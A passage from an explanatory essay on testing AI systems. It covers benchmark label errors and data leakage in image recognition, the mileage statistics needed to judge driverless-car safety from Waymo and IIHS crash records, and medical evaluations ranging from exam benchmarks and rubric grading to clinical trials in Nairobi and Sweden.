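Removing easy questions has another side effect. When an answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed, so a builder who keeps only the failures also collects the errors. Guo measures the effect with the formula

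θ = π*c* / *f*

where π is the share of wrong labels at the start, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled items that the builder keeps, *f* is the share of all items kept, and θ is the share of wrong labels in the finished benchmark. If 1% of the labels are wrong, all of those items remain, and the builder keeps one item in five, then 5% of the finished benchmark is wrong.

Guo ran 66 specialised models on the ImageNet validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label. The images that every model got wrong included about a fifth of all mislabelled images, but fewer than one in fifty of the correctly labelled ones. Su and colleagues checked the answers to their questions before removing any, which should keep the initial error rate low, but any remaining errors are likely to be among the questions that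 every model failed.

Models count poorly in other tests too. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), 20 people counted objects in 104 videos and gave the exact number 90.8% of the time on average. The best models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 26.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.1%. The conditions were unequal, because people could watch for as long as they liked while the models processed ten frames in a single pass. Still, the 64-point gap is far larger than the models' margin of error of about 9 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are both older than Astra, so the current gap may be smaller.

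How well a model counts also depends on what it is counting. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 96% of artificial images with fewer than 60 dots, but for only 51% of photographs with 8 to 80 objects. A tester who used only the dot images would have overestimated how well the model counts objects in photographs.

### Leaked images and rare conditions

Failing a well-checked fixed test set can count against a candidate within days, but passing is harder to interpret because the candidate may have seen the test images and learned their labels during training.

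Such leaks can happen by accident when developers collect training images from the web. Barbu and colleagues mention that researchers found overlap between ImageNet and a popular collection of bird photographs. Barbu's team prohibited any training on ObjectNet and put a red border one pixel wide around every image to make leaks easier to detect. Both measures depend on developers following the rules, and outsiders can look for the border only if they can inspect the training data.

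Testers can avoid known leaks by collecting new images and keeping them private, but then they must repeat the labelling and checking. A lower score on the new images wouldn't prove a leak, since scores fell sharply on the rebuilt ImageNet set because its images were harder. To separate the two causes, testers would need to run other models on both sets, including some that had not trained on the old images.

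Even without leaks, a fixed test set may contain too few examples of a rare condition to measure its effect. Volkov and colleagues marked images whose only labelled objects were reflections, for example in a mirror or in water. They found 228 among the 31,448 images with a single correct category. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% on these and 77.9% on the whole group. This 2.5-point gap is smaller than the 5.6-point margin of error on the 228 images, so the test can't show whether reflections make recognition harder for the model.

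A condition that occurs in one photograph in 10,000 would appear about five times in ImageNet's validation set. Finding 1,000 examples would require searching about ten million photographs. Testers can instead stage a rare condition, as Barbu and colleagues did with chairs at odd angles, but only if they think of it beforehand.

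## Driving: counting rare crashes in systems already on the road

Testers can't stage fatal crashes in public traffic, so to learn how often a driving system kills people, they have to let it drive on ordinary roads and count the deaths. Americans drive roughly 90 million miles per traffic death, so the count builds up very slowly.

### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their fatality rate is below a given value. The reasoning has four steps:

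1. Suppose the true rate is *r* deaths per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is then 1 − *r*.
2. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny.
3. To rule out the rate *r* with confidence *C*, this chance must be no greater than 1 − *C*. Otherwise a fleet with that rate could too easily have a clean record by luck.
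4. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives the distance:

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05), or about 3, is divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, which gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

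Newer death rates change the answer only slightly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. At that rate, the test would take 272 million miles. The distance grows as human drivers become safer, so the agency's estimate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), would raise it to 303 million miles. However, one quarter is a less reliable standard than a full year.

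These distances assume a perfect record. The same reasoning gives 435 million miles if one death occurs along the way, and 578 million if two do.

A system that is only somewhat better than people needs far more. Suppose its true rate is 20% below the human rate *H*. It will then have some fatal crashes, and testers must drive until the upper limit of its estimated rate falls below *H*:

0.8*H* + 1.645 √(0.8*H* / *n*) < *H*

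The factor 1.645 belongs to a one-sided test at 95% confidence. Solving for *n* gives about 54/*H*, or 5 billion miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's result as 225 years for the fleet of 100 cars, which agrees with this distance. (The article also prints "500 billion miles", a hundred times what those cars could drive in 225 years.)

Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was driving over 4 million miles a week by March 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months and 5 billion takes 24 years. More cars shorten the wait, but only after a company has put large numbers of them on public roads. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not show that the cars were safe, measured by deaths, before they went on sale, and that problem remains.

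### Less serious crashes as a substitute

Testers can get an answer sooner by counting events that happen more often. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators on board. That was enough to detect moderate or large differences in the frequency of minor collisions, but severe collisions are too rare over that distance. The table applies the formula for a clean record to four outcomes.

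| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 25 days |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |

The first rate is Kalra and Paddock's national rate. The other three are Waymo's published estimates for human drivers on the city streets where it operates.

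Minor crashes are a good substitute for fatal ones only if a system that avoids minor crashes also avoids fatal ones, and the two can have different causes. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported to NHTSA, the vehicles' speed changed by less than one mile per hour. A car could have many such bumps because other drivers roll into it at traffic lights, and those bumps would be little evidence of how it handles a pedestrian at night.

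### Waymo's own comparisons

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of the peer-reviewed studies in which Waymo researchers compared the company's cars with human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 55% fewer crashes of the kind that appear in police reports. The second study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians in that study, and 96% fewer that injured people at intersections.

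By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. It counts every crash that meets its criteria, regardless of fault. The next table breaks down the injury crashes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
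|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes fell the least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car ahead.

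The margin of error depends on the number of crashes as well as the number of miles. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 183, the reduction is between 79% and 85%. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the percentages imply about 3 where human drivers would have had 58, and the smaller count widens the range to between 85% and 99%.

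Neither range includes the uncertainty in the human figure. Police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the expected number would fall from 1,024 to about 700 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. This uncertainty is therefore larger than the sampling error, but far too small to reverse the result.

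### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US insurers, took a different approach to the reporting problem. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with the crash reports that NHTSA requires from companies with automated vehicles. Those reports include many incidents that no human driver would mention to the police, such as scraping the underside of the car while turning into a parking lot.

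They first removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road or occurred while a person was driving. They read the description of each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

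Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Judgements about which events to count were subjective, but counting every "maybe" as a crash biased the comparison against Waymo.

Results for smaller groups are much less certain. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. This does not contradict Waymo's 86% reduction in injuries to cyclists, because that later figure covers five times as many miles and counts only crashes with injuries.

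Injuries are hard to compare because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag, which does not depend on whether anyone is on board, fell by about as much as injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues' 68% figure includes crashes without injuries, so empty seats cannot explain it either.

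The study appeared in July 2026, about nineteen months after its data ended. Teoh and colleagues say that reading crash descriptions is unsustainable as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Regulators could avoid much of this delay by requiring standard crash codes and monthly mileage reports.

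Waymo is also the only company that publishes enough mileage data for such a calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the share of crashes that belongs to each type, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. But these shares don't measure how often crashes happen, so a company with the same mix of crashes as human drivers could still have twice as many per mile.

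### Which human drivers to compare with

The two research groups disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for the gap between their Phoenix estimates, 1.95 and 1.33, but for only a small part of the gap in San Francisco. Much of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, including dense districts, which have more crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by the method of Teoh and colleagues.

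Both baselines include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls this standard far too low. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a car "safe", and distinguish how people actually drive from how well a person could drive. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's search for a stricter standard, the behaviour of "a nominal safe driver". Such a standard is hard to apply because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. This gap matters for judging a candidate AGI because "Levels of AGI" compares systems with skilled adults.

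Another objection concerns the cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics who say that comparing vehicles full of expensive sensors with an ageing human fleet mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, on which Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re, tested this by adding a baseline of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results:

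| Insurance claims | Compared with all human drivers | Compared with drivers of newer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | −88% | −86% |
| Bodily injury | −92% | −90% |

Newer cars narrow the gap by only two points, which suggests that old vehicles account for little of it. Emergency braking is also unlikely to explain all of the large fall in intersection crashes, because it mainly prevents a car from hitting the one in front.

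*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with professional drivers working for Uber and other ride-hailing services. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers over about one million miles. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, had a significantly higher crash rate than the human drivers over about 750,000 miles. Because the two companies' results differed even in the same city, success by one driverless system is poor evidence about another.

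Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, Infobae reports. The crash comparisons also exclude freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped beforehand. None of the cities has much snow. The cars can also ask a remote human agent for information in difficult situations, so the crash record reflects the support staff's work as well as the car's driving.

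### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has driven too few miles for one. Figures from Teoh and colleagues help show why. In the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This is higher than the national rate of about 1.1 partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver.) Over Waymo's 50 million miles, average drivers would have had about 1.1 such crashes. Waymo had none, but average drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

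At the same rate, average drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most three of its crashes were fatal, not counting any for which it could not obtain a police report. If none was fatal, average drivers would do as well, with no fatal crashes over the same distance, about one time in 400. If all three were fatal, average drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

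Even the favourable case would need a more careful baseline. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Human drivers may have a lower fatal crash rate on these roads than they do on average.

The drop in less severe crashes correctly predicted a drop in serious injuries. The reduction was 68% for all crashes worth reporting to the police, 82% for crashes with any injury, and 95% for those with a serious injury or death. The 68% figure comes from a different study and period, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, but we can only guess the size of that reduction until there are enough deaths to compare.

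### Simulated and staged crashes

Developers can use simulation to test dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen. Researchers at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, a city near Phoenix, and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

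The road record is roughly consistent with the simulation. In Phoenix, Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death is 90% below the human rate. However, that figure is based on only about one such crash and measures a different outcome from the simulation, so the agreement is weak evidence that the simulation was accurate.

Simulation can also complete a record of supervised driving. When a trained operator takes control, developers can simulate what the car would have done if left alone. The 2020 Waymo report included these simulated collisions in its count. In 6.1 million supervised miles, it found only one collision in which the Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead, and that one was simulated. This fits well with later results from driving without operators, in which Teoh and colleagues found two such two-vehicle crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 91% below that of human drivers.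 This supports the method better than the Chandler result does, because the prediction came first and outsiders did the later count, although it concerns only one type of crash.

Reconstructed crashes include only accidents that people have already had, so they miss new kinds of accident. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged the person along the road. A simulation would have revealed the dragging only if someone had thought to run it past the first impact.

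Scenarios staged on a closed track also depend on the tester's imagination. Staged tests work well for parts such as airbags, which manufacturers can test in a laboratory. Kalra and Paddock attribute this to the airbag's simple design and well-defined operating conditions, while traffic is too varied and unpredictable to recreate in full. Simulation and staged tests can therefore reject a dangerous system quickly, but the value of a pass depends on how well the chosen situations represent real traffic.

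### Which miles still count after an update

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine driving by all its software and hardware versions, because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. The company points out that researchers studying emergency braking often pool systems from several manufacturers for the same reason. Newer versions account for a large share of the total, since the fleet drove roughly 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026.

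Pooling gives a fair estimate of the company's average effect, but it could hide a bad release. If one release drove 5 million miles with twice the usual rate of injury crashes, it would add three or four crashes to a total of 183, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%.

Comparing versions is difficult even with a year of data for each. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but these rates come from 16 and 47 crashes, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Some evidence does suggest that the crash rate relative to humans stays similar as the system changes. Successive studies, the first from 2017, put the crash rate of Waymo and its predecessor at 64%, 55% and 68% below the human rate, even though the technology and the areas changed considerably in between.

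Insurers face the same problem when they set a price from a customer's past record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies their solution to driverless cars, giving past evidence less weight when the operating conditions change. For example, if Waymo's miles from before 2026 counted for half as much, its total would shrink from 271 million to about 186 million. The right weight depends on how much the system has changed, which is hard to know before the new version has its own record.

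The time needed to test an update depends on the outcome being measured. At 4 million miles a week, the company could show within two days that a new version with a clean record causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and within a month that it causes fewer serious ones. Showing that it causes fewer deaths would take 16 months. If the company makes important changes more often than that, the evidence about deaths will always come from a mixture of versions, most of them out of date.

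Waymo answers that it approves each new release by checking it against its own safety criteria, rather than relying on crash statistics. It uses the road record afterwards to test whether those checks work. This is sensible, but confidence in the newest version then depends partly on tests the company runs itself.

None of this mileage would count as evidence for a general-purpose model connected to a car, because Waymo recorded it with a system built for driving. With 100 cars on the road day and night, the model would need about two weeks without an injury crash to show that its injury rate is lower than that of human drivers. If those cars carried trained safety operators, the operators would prevent some of the crashes that the test is meant to count, and testers would have to use simulation to account for the prevented crashes.

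## Medicine: from exam questions to trials with patients

Unlike driving, medicine has quick tests. A candidate can answer a set of doctors' exam questions within hours, and nobody gets hurt if it fails. Testing slows down as it moves closer to patients, because people have to use the system and some illnesses take years to appear.

### Exam questions

The best-known exam benchmark is MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its multiple-choice questions, including 12,723 in English, from professional medical board exams. The test set has 1,273 questions. One sample question in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and a heart murmur, lists his pulse and medication, and asks for the most likely cause of the finding.

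The best method of 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scores nearly perfectly on tests of medical knowledge, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that advanced models also match or exceed trained doctors on board exams about kidney disease.

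Grading takes almost no time because a program only has to compare letters. With 1,273 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of 1.2 points. Wrong answer keys can distort the score, as wrong labels did on ImageNet, but the question format is a bigger limitation. An exam question states the relevant facts and lists the right answer among the options, whereas a doctor seeing a patient has to work out much of this.

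### Conversations graded by doctors' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests free-form replies instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic scenarios in 49 languages. Each scenario is a conversation that ends with a message from the user, and the candidate writes the reply.

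Doctors wrote a *rubric* for each conversation, a list of criteria for judging the reply. A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good reply contains, such as advice to call an ambulance, and negative points if it describes an error or a danger. A language model, GPT-4.1, then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the scoring rule:

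score = points for all criteria met / maximum possible positive points

For example, a rubric might give 5, 3 and 2 points for three pieces of useful advice and deduct 4 for recommending an unsafe drug. A reply that earns the 5 and the 2 but also recommends the drug scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, limited to between 0 and 1.

The Decoder reports that the rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in total. At one minute per criterion, a doctor would need 800 hours to grade one candidate. Automated grading removes that delay.

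By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored replies that doctors wrote. But *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench is a third lower than the average, and that models remain unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that doctors bring to a chatbot at work, such as writing documents or researching a treatment. Three or more doctors wrote and revised each rubric in three phases, according to the paper *HealthBench Professional*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

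| Source of the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |

OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, which is a reason for caution. But the designers chose conversations that its models found difficult, and about a third came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses. That selection should have lowered the models' scores relative to the doctors', so it can't explain the models' lead. The rubric format might explain it, because a doctor who answers correctly in two sentences can lose points for leaving things out, while a chatbot usually writes at length.

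### How far the grading can be trusted

Checking an automated grader requires doctors to judge the same replies. The percentage of judgments on which the grader and doctors agree would be a misleading measure, because doctors mark most criteria as met. In HealthBench's own check, doctors marked 77% as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time.

Researchers therefore use the *macro F1* score. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", they count the criteria on which grader and doctor both gave that verdict, double that count, and divide it by the number of times the grader gave the verdict plus the number of times the doctor did. They then average the two results. The grader that always answers "met" gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. On a Chinese benchmark with similar rubrics, *ClinConsensus* (2026)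 reports scores of 0.78 and 0.74 for GPT-5.1 as grader, measured against two different groups of doctors.

These scores are well below 1, but doctors also disagree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 doctors. Doctors who judged the same criterion for the same reply disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and doctors fell in the same range as agreement between doctors, 55% to 75%. The two doctors who graded replies for Hisada and colleagues' Japanese version gave the same verdict 75.6% of the time.

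Differences in doctors' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Test builders could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by writing clearer conversations, although Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of it.

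Random disagreement matters little to an average over thousands of criteria. Errors that no criterion mentions are more serious, because they cost the candidate nothing. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested for them as follows:

1. OpenAI's o3 wrote a reply to a benchmark question.
2. Another model inserted one medical error, such as a wrong dose or a drug that is unsafe for the patient, and left the rest unchanged.
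3. Automated checks confirmed that the error was present and could affect diagnosis or treatment.
4. The same grader scored both replies against the same rubric.

On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark, a reply with an inserted error often got the same score as the reply without it. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no visible difference to the score. In 80.3% of the reviews, doctors and other clinical staff judged that the inserted error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

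Rubrics worked better when their criteria named specific facts. In a separate experiment with difficult errors, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria, and the share of pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. But the person writing a rubric has to anticipate which facts to check.

A rubric that is right in one country can also be wrong in another. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 conversations to Japanese medicine, changing details such as emergency numbers, drug ingredients and blood-pressure guidelines. Compared with plain translation, the adaptation reversed 17.7% of the verdicts on criteria whose text had changed, while grading the same material twice reversed 7.3%. The ranking of 18 models stayed much the same, as model rankings did when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set.

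### Doctors and patients using a model

An experiment with people can show whether a model's knowledge helps anyone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference works. Each doctor had one hour for up to six cases, all adapted from real patients and never released to the public.

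For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, that interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

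The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, and its median score was 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, but the interval ran from 2 to 30 points. The model answered only six cases, three times each.

Other trials found larger benefits for the people using a model. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) found a benefit for students, who have less knowledge to rely on.

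Members of the public fared worse in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults, which Bean, Rocher and colleagues reported in February 2026 in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Each participant received a medical scenario and had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Doctors wrote ten scenarios for the trial, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. The rest used any other source they liked, such as a search engine.

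People with a language model made no better decisions than those without one, even though the models did well on standard tests on their own. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that none of the models was "ready for deployment in direct patient care". However, the participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain may describe it differently.

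### Why the model did better alone

In both trials, users and the model worked together poorly, but the two kinds of user had different problems. Goh's doctors had the complete case, so missing information can't explain their results. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 through repeated testing, while the doctors got no training in writing them. Doctors may also have stuck to their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* stresses that the trial did not test these explanations.

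The scoring may also account for some of the gap. Doctors earned points for every relevant finding they wrote down and had an hour for the cases, while GPT-4 can list findings in seconds. We don't know how much of its 16-point lead comes from better diagnosis and how much from more complete written answers.

Bean's participants had to decide for themselves what to tell the model, and many did not know what information it needed. Small changes in wording produced very different answers. Replies often mixed good advice with bad, and users struggled to tell the two apart.

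Losses of this kind multiply, so a model with excellent exam results could leave more than half of its users without the right answer. As an invented example, suppose a model names the right condition 95% of the time when it has all the facts, users supply those facts in 70% of conversations, and 70% of those who receive the right answer recognise it. Only 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 47% of users would then identify the right condition.

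This is not entirely the users' fault. Patients rarely know which symptoms matter, and drawing them out is part of a doctor's job. If a candidate is supposed to match a doctor, it should be tested on whether it asks for missing information, and an exam that supplies all the facts does not test this. Goh and colleagues note the same limitation in their own trial, which did not test how well GPT-4 interviews a patient.

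### A trial in working clinics

Written cases also leave out busy waiting rooms, slow computers and patients who don't get better. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test a language model in real visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the results from 15 clinics and almost 40,000 visits.

The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. It showed a green light if it found no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red one that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still made all decisions. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

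| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

This amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, but random assignment and blind rating make it hard to attribute the result to wishful thinking.

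Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the records. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% using GPT-4.1's ratings and 13% using the doctors', and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. One possible reason is that OpenAI's models favour similar treatments, so GPT-4.1 gives higher ratings to notes that followed GPT-4o's advice. Replacing the doctors with GPT-4.1 would have saved time but produced a larger estimate.

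Fewer errors in the records did not clearly make patients feel better. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily produce that difference. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

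With *p*₁ = 0.038 and *p*₂ = 0.043, *n* is about 24,400. The study had outcomes for fewer than 8,000 patients in each group, because only about 39% of visits led to a completed call. To reach *n* at the same pace and response rate, Penda would have needed more than eight months, and the study ran for eleven weeks. It would have needed even more patients than *n*, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so add less information. Adding clinics could shorten the trial, because the outcome takes only eight days to observe.

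### Outcomes that take years

Some outcomes take a long time to appear, however many patients take part. The Swedish MASAI trial compared breast screening with and without AI support for reading the scans. The AI system it tested does only that job, but testing the same claim about any other system would take as long.

A scan that misses a cancer looks just like a scan of a healthy breast until the cancer shows itself. MASAI therefore counted *interval cancers*, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Intelligibberish's *AI Mammography Detects 9% More Breast Cancers in Landmark Trial* (2026) gives the enrolment dates. The final result appeared in *The Lancet*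 on 31 January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined:

- Enrolment ran from April 2021 to December 2022, about 20 months.
- The two-year wait for the last women to join ended in December 2024.
- Analysis and publication took another 13 months.

More hospitals could have shortened enrolment, and a faster analysis could have saved most of a year. Even if enrolment and analysis had each taken a month, the result would still have taken 26 months. If a language model had entered such a trial in April 2021, ChatGPT would have been released before enrolment ended.

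Rare outcomes add to the delay. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, among nearly 106,000 women, or about 82 cases against 93. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial could show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, which was its aim. Confirming a 12% reduction would take about 590,000 women in each group, by the formula used for Penda.

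Some measures were available sooner. MASAI had already shown that screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But extra detections can include slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, so counting detections can't replace counting the cancers that screening missed.

### Whether exam scores could replace the trials

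Exam scores partly predict clinical results, and a developer might argue that they do so well enough to make these trials unnecessary. GPT-4's knowledge carried over to Goh's unpublished cases, where it outscored doctors, and it helped doctors in the trial on managing patients. GPT-4o, which had nearly perfect exam results, reduced errors in Nairobi. A model that failed medical exams would be very unlikely to do any of this, so a low score is a good reason not to start a trial.

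A high exam score is much less informative. The Nairobi study and the Oxford trial both used GPT-4o, with the same medical knowledge. In Nairobi it reduced errors among trained clinicians whose notes it could read, but in the Oxford trial it gave members of the public no measurable advantage over a search engine, so no single exam score could have predicted both results.

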